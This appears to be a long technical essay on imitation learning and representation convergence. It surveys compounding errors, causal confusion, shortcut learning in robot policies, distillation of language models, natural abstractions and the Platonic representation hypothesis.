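The elimination argument also depends on the learner matching the demonstrator's action exactly. A learner can match a button press or a word exactly, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error in use can then exceed the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with *T*, which is far worse than *T*². This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves.

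In a simple example with invented numbers, a vehicle left alone reduces any deviation from its path by 10% per step. The demonstrator steers against the deviation and removes another 10% of it, leaving 80% after each step. A learner that gets the response slightly wrong might steer with the deviation instead, adding 20%, so that the deviation grows by 10% per step. A deviation of 1 millimetre would then reach almost 14 metres after 100 steps. But the demonstrator always keeps the deviation close to zero, and at 1 millimetre the two responses differ by only 0.3 millimetres, so the demonstrations provide little evidence for telling the safe response from the disastrous one.

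A cautious learner could do nothing here, but then it would not be imitating. The proof uses this conflict by setting up two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. Each expert would destabilise the other's system, and any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the demonstrations well destabilises at least one of them. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than every policy they trained.

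Demonstrations that vary enough around the usual path prevent this exponential growth in errors, and policies that are not smooth, or that choose at random among quite different actions, can also prevent it. But if the system is unstable when nobody is steering it, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs avoids exponential growth in every case.

### Acting without looking

Another remedy, action chunking, is already standard in robotics. The policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it observes the situation again. This can help because the harm in the example above came from the learner's bad responses to what it observed, and a stable system damps errors between observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that sufficiently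 long chunks avoid exponential growth in error if the system is stable without feedback. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller holds the arm to the position the policy commands.

For systems that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The expert then has to correct the resulting deviations, so the recordings include those corrections. This is the same remedy as Pomerleau's shifted images, and the expert doesn't have to come back and label the learner's mistakes.

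*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much of chunking's success in practice comes from stability. It points out that most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while people remember what they have been doing. A person demonstrating a grasp might pause for a second before closing the gripper. A robot trained on that demonstration that sees only two frames of a motionless arm cannot tell how long the pause has lasted, so it may go on waiting. If it executes a chunk of actions instead, it can continue through the pause to the grasp.

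To separate the explanations, Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, including assembling a table, with at least 200 demonstrations per task. The demonstrations came from two kinds of automatic expert, one that acted only on the present situation and one that also used its history. When the expert had no memory, the robots generally did best if they took a new observation after every action. In the table task, a form of DAgger that reduced compounding errors changed the best chunk length much less than the type of expert did. Policies with a long enough memory no longer benefited from executing actions in chunks. But longer memory risks causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action.

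The two accounts are compatible, because a theorem can show that something is possible without showing how often it happens. The two groups still disagree about one experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped even though the expert had no memory and the robot could see everything. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this result came from too little training data, or from discarding the failed attempts of an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time. Their evidence suggests that robots copying people have often failed because they lacked memory, a human capacity that the demonstrators relied on.

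### Knowing when to stop

So far we have assumed that the world works the same way in training and in use. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers a car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and meets a blizzard. The same turn of the wheel now has a different effect, and no amount of sunny driving would teach the car what to do, so the paper lets it stop instead.

Their learner has full demonstrations from the old conditions. From the new ones it has only recordings of where the expert went, such as dashcam footage, which don't show how the expert used the controls. It must rarely stop in the old conditions, and in the new ones it must perform almost as well as the expert until it stops.

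In this method, the learner follows one rule that fits the demonstrations and, at every step, compares it with a few of the many others that also fit. It continues while they all agree and stops at the first disagreement, because the demonstrations don't determine what the expert would do there. A small number of rules is enough. If 100 rules were drawn at random from the same pool, any given one would have at most a 1% chance of being the first to disagree, ahead of all the others. Goel and colleagues use game theory to extend this result to the expert's own rule, which isn't drawn at random.

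The guarantee ignores whatever happens after the learner stops. That suits a car that can pull over better than an aircraft.

### Does generated text drift away from human text?

Text generation fits the same framework. In Sun and van der Schaar's formulation, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new situation is that text plus the token. Pretraining is then behaviour cloning with a vast number of writers as demonstrators. When the model is used, it continues its own text rather than the human-written text it continued in training.

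Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous output can be wrong about 29 times in 100 when it has to rely on its own. This happens, for instance, in a sequence where each symbol, A or B, should repeat the last one, because one slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip reverses it.

In talks from 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used a similar calculation to argue that language models of this kind have no future. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer unacceptable, and later tokens cannot correct it, then an answer of *n* tokens is acceptable with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *e* = 0.01, the probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. This is the permanent slip from the table, applied to text. The arithmetic is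 right, but it assumes that *e* stays the same and that errors are permanent.

The first assumption can be too optimistic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet the models became less accurate as it went on. To test whether length alone was responsible, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. At the same point in the task, models made more new errors when the record contained more wrong totals. Larger models also showed the effect, but models that reasoned at length before each answer largely avoided it.

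It makes sense for a predictor of human text to repeat earlier mistakes, because they are evidence about the writer. A few spellings of "colour" show which of two authors is writing, and a few wrong totals suggest that the writer is bad at sums and will probably get the next one wrong too. Someone adding up a column for themselves doesn't have this reason to repeat a mistake.

There is stronger evidence against the assumption that errors are permanent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by METR in November 2026, reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the time horizon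 was about one hour. Suppose a 27-hour task takes a model a million tokens. Under LeCun's formula, a model that succeeds half the time could make a fatal error only once in 1.4 million tokens. Models working on software make visible errors more often than that, such as running commands that fail, so most of their errors cannot be fatal.

Succeeding half the time is still a modest standard. If fatal errors came at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no horizon for 99% because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of using an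 automatic check.

Even a modest ability to notice and repair errors can keep a model on track for most of a long task. Suppose a model makes an error at 1% of steps, as before, but has a 20% chance of repairing it at each later step. As the task gets longer, the share of steps it spends off track levels off at about 5%, or 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20). Without repairs, that share climbs towards 100%.

A model can reread its earlier text and repair a faulty step. It can learn to do this from examples of people correcting themselves in human writing, though authors and editors remove most of these before publication. A model that writes software also gets error messages and test results, and can edit a file again if something is wrong. Some other actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

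Sun and van der Schaar note that language models can learn self-reflection through reinforcement learning. Like DAgger, this training puts the model in situations its own actions produced, including bad ones. But it uses a score instead of an expert's advice, so the model can learn to recover from its mistakes without seeing how a person would do it.

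## Can a system copy the action and miss the reason for it?

Compounding errors start with a small inaccuracy, but some learners fail even though they predict the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly, because they base their predictions on something that did not cause those actions.

### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, and a second network with the same design learns from the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the recorded driving well. On the road, the network trained without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only if the light is already on.

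Training favours the brake light because it almost always matches what the driver is doing. Suppose the driver brakes 100 times in an hour, for three seconds each time, and a camera records ten frames per second. In each frame, the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is 200 frames out of 36,000, or 0.6%. A rule based on pedestrians and traffic lights would have to be right in more than 99.4% of frames to score better. Yet a car that follows the light rule would never start braking, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

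Giving the network more information can therefore make it a worse copy of the driver. When the dashboard is visible, the network no longer has to predict braking from the road. It can use the dashboard instead, which is an easier predictor but works only while someone else is driving.

Those 200 frames contradict the light rule, but Foster and colleagues' guarantee that training eliminates such rules holds only if the learner can represent the driver's own rule exactly. If it can't, every available rule makes some mistakes, and the light rule may make the fewest.

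De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by giving learners the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input in five simulated tasks. In three Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The demonstrators were trained networks, and all the learners predicted the demonstrators' held-out actions with almost no error. But learners with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as learners without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the number improved the predictions but made the play worse.

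Wang and colleagues ran a driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, but it had about twice as many collisions.

Their remedy is to test the possible causes by experiment. If the input has *n* features, the demonstrator might respond to any subset of them, which gives 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities, or about a billion for the 30 features they used in Pong. They train a single network to predict the action from any subset by hiding features at random. The network then plays with different subsets, and a linear regression on the total rewards estimates how much each feature helps, so they don't have to test every subset. In Pong, this method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. If an expert is available, they can instead ask the expert what to do in the situations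 where the candidate policies disagree most.

Tens of trial runs were enough to recover most of the lost performance in the two simplest tasks, but asking the expert did not work for the Atari games. The researchers had also planted the misleading feature themselves. Both versions need information that the recordings do not contain, either a reward or an expert's answers. Such extra information seems necessary because the light and the braking always go together in the recordings.

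### Repeating the last action

Even without a dashboard light, a learner can infer what the demonstrator just did from two consecutive camera frames, because they show whether the car is moving. A moving car usually keeps moving, so the learner may simply repeat the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this failure the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Their example is a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats its previous action is right at every moment of the recording except when the light turns green, and in use it never sets off.

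Researchers trained policies to imitate an expert from two consecutive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then measured how well the previous nine actions predicted the next one. In every task, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For a hopping robot, the imitator's prediction error was one-eighth of the expert's. Some policies trained to imitate a running robot never started to move.

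A single frame doesn't show speed, and policies given only one frame did worse on most of the tasks. Wen and colleagues therefore kept the history, but trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation and trained the policy to make this difficult. The second network also received the correct next action, so the policy wasn't penalized for keeping information that the previous and next actions shared. One version of the method predicted the hopping expert's next action about ten times worse than plain cloning did, but received more than twice the reward.

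The problem may have changed form since then. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that modern diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise, depend on past actions less than the expert does. But histories contain other misleading patterns, and *BPP* (2026) reports that adding histories still often hurts robot imitation. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports that more data substantially reduces the difficulty.

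The self-driving company Waymo encountered both kinds of failure on a larger scale. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 30 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. The network received an overhead map with other vehicles drawn as boxes, so it did not have to learn to interpret camera images. Even so, it could learn a rule that made it stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down. To prevent this, the researchers hid the car's past motion in half the examples.

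Even then, imitation alone was not enough. In 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, the network hit the car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. It also failed every test of recovering from a bad starting position. The final version also trained on artificially disturbed paths, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. For a random half of the examples, its training did not use what the human driver had done. This version hit the parked car in 10% of encounters, recovered from every bad starting position, and went on to drive a real car. Yet on 10,000 recorded examples, it predicted the human's path less accurately than the network trained only to imitate. How closely a network matched human driving on recordings was therefore a poor guide to how well it could drive.

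### When the demonstrator knew something the learner cannot see

In these examples the learner's inputs included the true cause, but often they don't. A doctor's notes record a prescription but not everything the doctor noticed in the room.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use an example of two boxes to explain what goes wrong. One box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

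1. At the start, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2, which is correct.
2. If an expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty. This is also correct, because experts never open the wrong box.
3. Now the model has to act in the expert's place. It draws a box from its own prediction, say box 1, and adds that choice to the record.
4. The record is now identical to one that an expert would have produced, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is 1/2, because the choice was a coin toss.

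An expert's choice is evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused it, but the location had no influence on the model's choice. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the outcome. Conditioning treats the action as something observed:

*P*(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) *P*(*a* | θ) *P*(*o* | θ, *a*).

Intervening treats it as something set from outside, written do(*a*):

*P*(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) *P*(*o* | θ, *a*).

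The only difference is the factor *P*(*a* | θ), which is the evidence from the choice itself. After an intervention, the learner can learn from the results of its action but not from the fact that it took that action.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model trained on this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The best arm loses a third as often as the others, so the odds that arm 3 is best should fall to a third. But the expert is six times more likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. If the model treats its own pull as evidence, as though the expert had made it, it multiplies the odds by 6 × 1/3 = 2 and becomes more confident in arm 3 despite the loss.

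| Losing pulls of arm 3 in a row | Probability that arm 3 is best, conditioning | Probability that arm 3 is best, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

For someone watching the real expert, 89% would be right, because an expert who keeps pulling a losing arm probably has a good reason. In one simulated run, the conditioning model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, though arm 1 was best. In all three runs with intervention, the model was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end.

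This looks like the copycat problem, but more data would not fix it, because the conditioning model already predicts experts perfectly. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact says which action they would have taken. DAgger collects the same kind of labels for a different purpose. Ortega and colleagues also show that the problem has no general solution from recordings alone without assumptions about what the demonstrator knew.

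The same applies to language models, which learn from writers who knew things that their texts don't show. In the earlier example of two authors, a model that happened to write "colour" became more likely to continue like author A. That was harmless because the letter had no real author for the model to misidentify. But if a model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, the same process leads it to treat its guess as information about the menu. The effect is small when the rest of the context already provides the answer, for example when the menu is in the prompt.

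### Robots trained on pooled demonstrations

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models. They start from a network trained on images and text, then learn from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. No single laboratory can record enough demonstrations, so developers pool them. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recordings. When told to "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulated scene, three policies trained on it instead picked up a Coke can, a task from a different dataset in the pool.

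Each laboratory tends to use its own tasks, camera positions and backgrounds, so a system can predict the likely tasks from how the scene looks. For two datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, Xing and colleagues measure the association between viewpoint and task as 4 / (*C* + 4), where *C* is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the association is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each has four tasks and four viewpoints, all equally common, *C* is 8 and the association falls to a third.

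In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a policy called π₀ on a real robot arm. In the training demonstrations, one object appeared only from one camera position and another only from a second. When the positions were swapped, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the task it had learned from that viewpoint. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both positions raised success with the original two to 75%. Adding artificially generated views instead raised it to 55%. More variety does not always help. In simulation, giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint reduced success to zero, because each viewpoint then identified a task.

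Ordinary tests can miss such failures. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that never received the instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that did.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies by swapping the positions of the requested object and another one. Five almost always reached for the place where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π₀.₅, reached the object itself in 42 of 200 attempts. Asking for a different object in an unchanged scene revealed two shortcuts. Three policies ignored the request and went to the scene's usual target. The others usually went to where the newly requested object had stood during training.

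The researchers found that π₀.₅ internally linked the object's name to the right part of the image even when the arm went elsewhere. The instruction could affect the arm's movement through the image or directly, so they blocked each route in turn. By a stricter count, the unaltered policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With objects in their usual places, the policy still succeeded in 199 of 200 attempts without the direct route. The policy had therefore learned both to find the object and to recall its usual place, and nothing in training had required it to choose between them. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised task success on a larger set of moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

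This is some of the clearest evidence that a system can take a shortcut in its behaviour and still have the intended ability, but the result doesn't hold for every policy or object. In π₀, an earlier model in the same family, neither block produced any reaches to the moved object.

### Copying a stronger chatbot

Language models can also learn from the outputs of other models, which is called distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and human raters found their answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But the models did not match its accuracy, and on tests of knowledge and skill that the copied answers did not cover, they closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT.

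Hidden information helps explain this. ChatGPT's answer to a factual question draws on facts stored in its weights. A smaller model without those facts can predict the answer's confident tone but not its content.

Distillation worked much better once the examples included the reasoning as well as the answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1, most of them worked solutions. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead of on R1's examples solved 47%.

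*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li and colleagues, 2025) investigated what such a model learns. Training on about 17,000 worked solutions raised another 32-billion-weight model's score on the same competition by 40 percentage points, to 56.7%. Training only on solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by just 3.2%, whereas shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. The model seems to have learned mainly how to organise a long solution, including when to check a step or go back, and to have applied this to mathematics already learned in pretraining.

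## Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

A network trained on recordings of a driver who brakes for pedestrians may instead learn to brake for a dashboard light. Such mismatches might be rare, though, if the world makes some concepts so useful that nearly every good learner acquires them. A model could then share people's concepts even if it resembled people in no other way.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

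John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), defends a strong version of this idea. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post in which Wentworth planned how to test it, divides it into three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself holds the information that matters far away.
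2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.

A flywheel contains a vast number of atoms, but an engineer needs little more than its mass, shape and speed to predict its effect on the rest of an engine. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains that such summaries let a system predict well without tracking a huge number of small details. Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical and the third as mathematical.

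Human cultures look like a counterexample to the idea that different learners arrive at the same concepts. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader objected that people who speak different languages or work in different academic fields use different abstractions, although their brains are nearly identical. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, but sometimes it did not exist.

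Wentworth replied that a mind need not use every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island, for example, may never need the concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions have gaps between them, so if two people both have an intuitive notion of snow, their notions cannot differ only slightly. That would explain how people learn what a word means from a few examples.

The first reader suggested distinguishing two hypotheses. Under the "useful abstraction hypothesis", there is a manageable number of good concepts, while under the "unique" version there is a single natural choice. The navigators are evidence against only the unique version. A third reader doubted that all human concepts are equally natural. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice probably also depends on human social instincts and their evolutionary history.

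### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the convergence claim a precise form. A latent is a variable that an observer does not see but uses to explain what it does see. Suppose the observations come in two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for an observer who knows Λ, neither part carries any further information about the other, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
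- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Real cases usually meet these conditions only approximately. For redundancy, this means an observer who has seen one part may still be slightly uncertain about Λ.

If a coin of unknown bias lands heads 530 times in 1,000 flips, an observer who knew nothing about the coin beforehand will expect about 530 heads in a second batch of 1,000. An observer who knows that the coin lands heads 53% of the time expects 530 whatever happened in the first batch, so the bias mediates between the batches. The bias can also be estimated from either batch alone, with a standard error of √(0.53 × 0.47 / 1,000), or about 0.016, so it is a natural latent to roughly that precision.

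Other summaries of the same flips meet only one of the conditions. Either batch is usually enough to tell which side the coin favours, but a coin that favours heads could have a bias of 0.55 or 0.95, so the first batch still helps predict the second even when that side is known. A complete list of the first 1,000 flips mediates, because it leaves nothing more to learn from the first batch, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second.

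Redundancy also depends on how an observer divides the system. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so redundancy appears only when the flips are grouped into batches. Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. The temperature can be estimated from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and chunks that are far apart have nothing else in common.

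### What the theorems guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but explain them with different latents. Their first theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. This is because *X*₁ and *X*₂ each reveal the redundant latent, so they share that information, and everything they share has to pass through the mediator.

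They calculate this for the coin, assuming every bias is equally likely beforehand. The redundant variable is the median of a batch, which shows the side that came up more often. Someone who has seen one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

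The second theorem concerns translation. For Alice to be sure that her latent can be computed from Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, hers must be natural. This is because Bob could use the whole first batch as his latent, or the whole second batch, since each mediates trivially. Alice's latent must then be computable from each batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

If Alice stores a coin's bias and Bob stores its first 1,000 flips, we can estimate the bias from Bob's record to within about 0.016, but we can't recover the flips from the bias. If both latents are natural, we can translate each into the other.

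These results are weaker than the convergence claim. Some systems have no natural latent. When there is one, the theorems guarantee that a translation exists, but it could be very hard to find or compute. They also don't show that a learner will represent the natural latent in any convenient form. Wentworth and Lorell expect that learners with limited capacity often will, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that still mediates between the system's parts, but they offer this as an intuition.

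The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts and make identical predictions about both. Two trained networks agree only roughly, and they are likely to agree least on unfamiliar inputs.

Whether a latent is natural also depends on the data. In the collection of cow photographs described earlier, you can nearly always tell from either the animal or the background alone whether the picture shows a cow, so "cow in a pasture" nearly meets both conditions. If the collection also had enough cows on beaches, you could no longer tell from the background. A learner could therefore find a natural latent of a skewed collection and still have the wrong concept for other data.

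### Sharks, dolphins and squid

In May 2026 Jan Kulveit, who had disputed Yudkowsky's argument about text prediction, proposed a weaker "convergent abstraction hypothesis". He thinks learners that face similar data and similar pressures, such as the need to compress what they observe, arrive at similar concepts, but that these concepts may differ under a new architecture or a different kind of training. In the same way, sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because all had to move fast through water, while squid, which hunt in the same water but have no spine, look quite different.

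Learners whose environments overlap more should then have more concepts in common. Kulveit would expect aliens to discover arithmetic and the concept of approximate objects because they live under the same physics as we do. Aliens of about our size would probably also have concepts like "container" and "obstacle". They would probably need to study human life or train on human data to learn concepts such as money or promises.

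Strong optimisation can also expose differences between two concepts that usually agree. Suppose two tests for a safe bridge give the same result on 99.9% of possible designs. An engineer who tries a few designs will probably never notice the difference. But if a program searches a million designs for the cheapest one that passes the first test, the tests will disagree on about a thousand of them, and the program's choice may well be one of those. Image classifiers have the same weakness when a barely visible change to a photograph of an apple makes them label it a toaster. Kulveit worries that a model's concept of goodness may match the human one in ordinary conversation but fail in this way once a powerful system optimises for it.

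Both hypotheses predict that similar models trained on similar data will agree, so that agreement does not favour either. A better test would change the learner while keeping what it has to predict the same. If Wentworth is right, the changed learner should still learn the concepts that meet the two conditions. If only the weaker hypothesis is true, agreement should fade as the learners become less alike, even for those concepts. Researchers could also check in advance which concepts meet the conditions in a given dataset, then see whether models agree on those more than on others. They could also optimise inputs against one model and show them to another, to test whether the two still agree on such inputs.

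Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) come close to the first kind of test in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input into a short code and rebuild the input from it. The two networks in each pair started from different random weights. Under ordinary training, none of 48 pairs agreed closely on the distances between codes, or on which codes were nearest to each other, however much data they had. When training also penalised large weights, pairs agreed reliably when they had at least 4,096 examples.

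More data does not help here because the first half of the network can stretch the code in some direction and the second half can shrink it back, leaving the rebuilt input unchanged. Only the penalty favours one amount of stretching over another. So a detail of the training procedure, rather than the world, decided whether the representations matched, as Kulveit would expect. But with enough data, a simple linear formula turns one run's code into the other's, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorems guarantee only that such a translation exists. The effect was also weaker in networks trained on images. With 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on nearest neighbours even without the penalty.

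### Comparing the insides of two networks

The largest body of evidence on convergence concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. The hypothesis is named after Plato's theory that a single realm of ideal forms lies behind the varied things we perceive.

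A vision model might turn a photograph into 1,024 numbers and a language model might turn its caption into 4,096, with no known correspondence between the individual numbers. Researchers therefore give both models the same items and compare how the two models relate those items to one another.

One measure is mutual nearest neighbours, which compares the *k* items closest to each item in model A with the *k* closest in model B. The score is the fraction of entries the two lists have in common, averaged over all items. If the lists have ten entries and three match on average, the score is 0.3.

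The other common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Each model yields an *n*-by-*n* table of similarities between items, after subtracting the average representation. With *K*<sub>A</sub> and *K*<sub>B</sub> as the two tables,

CKA = ⟨*K*<sub>A</sub>, *K*<sub>B</sub>⟩ / (‖*K*<sub>A</sub>‖ ‖*K*<sub>B</sub>‖).

The numerator multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their overall size. The score is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by rotation and scale.

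The measures can give very different results. Suppose model A places two cats at positions 0 and 1 on a line, two dogs at 10 and 11, and two lorries at 20 and 21. Model B swaps the cats and the dogs and leaves the lorries in place. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so with *k* = 1 the neighbour score is a perfect 1. CKA is only 0.25, because the dogs are closer to the lorries in model A and the cats are closer in model B.

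### How much agreement comes from chance

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions, and found more overlap between the models' nearest neighbours as the language models became more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a larger model can get a higher similarity score without having any more in common with the model it is compared to.

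Part of the problem is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. With many dimensions and few items, almost every item lies nearly at right angles to every other. Each model's similarity table then has large entries on the diagonal, where it compares an item with itself, and small ones elsewhere. Two such tables look alike even if the models have nothing in common. Shi and colleagues give exact formulas for the score to expect from randomly paired items. Here *r* is a representation's effective number of dimensions, which gives less weight to directions along which the items vary little.

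| Measure | Expected score for random pairings | Value for 1,024 items |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours | *k* / (*n* − 1) | 0.01 with *k* = 10 |
| CKA | √(*r*<sub>A</sub> *r*<sub>B</sub>) / (*n* − 1) | 0.10 if both *r* are 100, 0.49 if both are 500 |
| Debiased CKA, a corrected version | 0 | 0 |

The researcher can keep *k* fixed, but the effective dimension depends on the model. A CKA of 0.5 could therefore be strong evidence of similarity for one pair of models and no evidence for another.

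A second problem is that depth can inflate the similarity score. Researchers don't know in advance which layers should match, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 chances for a lucky match. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

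To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They set the threshold τ at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed. A real score *s* then becomes (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if it is below the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20.

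Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and other global measures showed similar drops. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seemed to match in which items are close but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because models that matched in all their distances would also match in their neighbours.

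*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests why different models might give an object the same neighbours but place it at different distances from other objects. In the paper's account, an object's representation is roughly a weighted sum of a few vectors, one for each attribute. The models give an object the same attributes but weight them differently. A horse and a donkey share so many attributes that they stay close under most weightings, while the distance from a horse to a lorry can vary a lot.

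They also doubt that the effect of width is entirely spurious. A wider network has more room to keep its attribute vectors from interfering with one another, which could raise real agreement as well as chance agreement. They found that language models agreed more with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, on common words than on rare ones. The shortfall in agreement shrank roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error does. Some of the disagreement between models may therefore come from too little data rather than from different concepts, which would fit the idea of natural abstractions.

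### Can calibration hide real agreement?

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues replied that the correction can remove a genuine trend when it calibrates the maximum score over layers. In the real data, the maximum comes from whichever layers match best. In the shuffled data, it tends to come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, because their chance scores are highest. These may be different layers, so the correction can subtract one layer's chance level from another layer's score.

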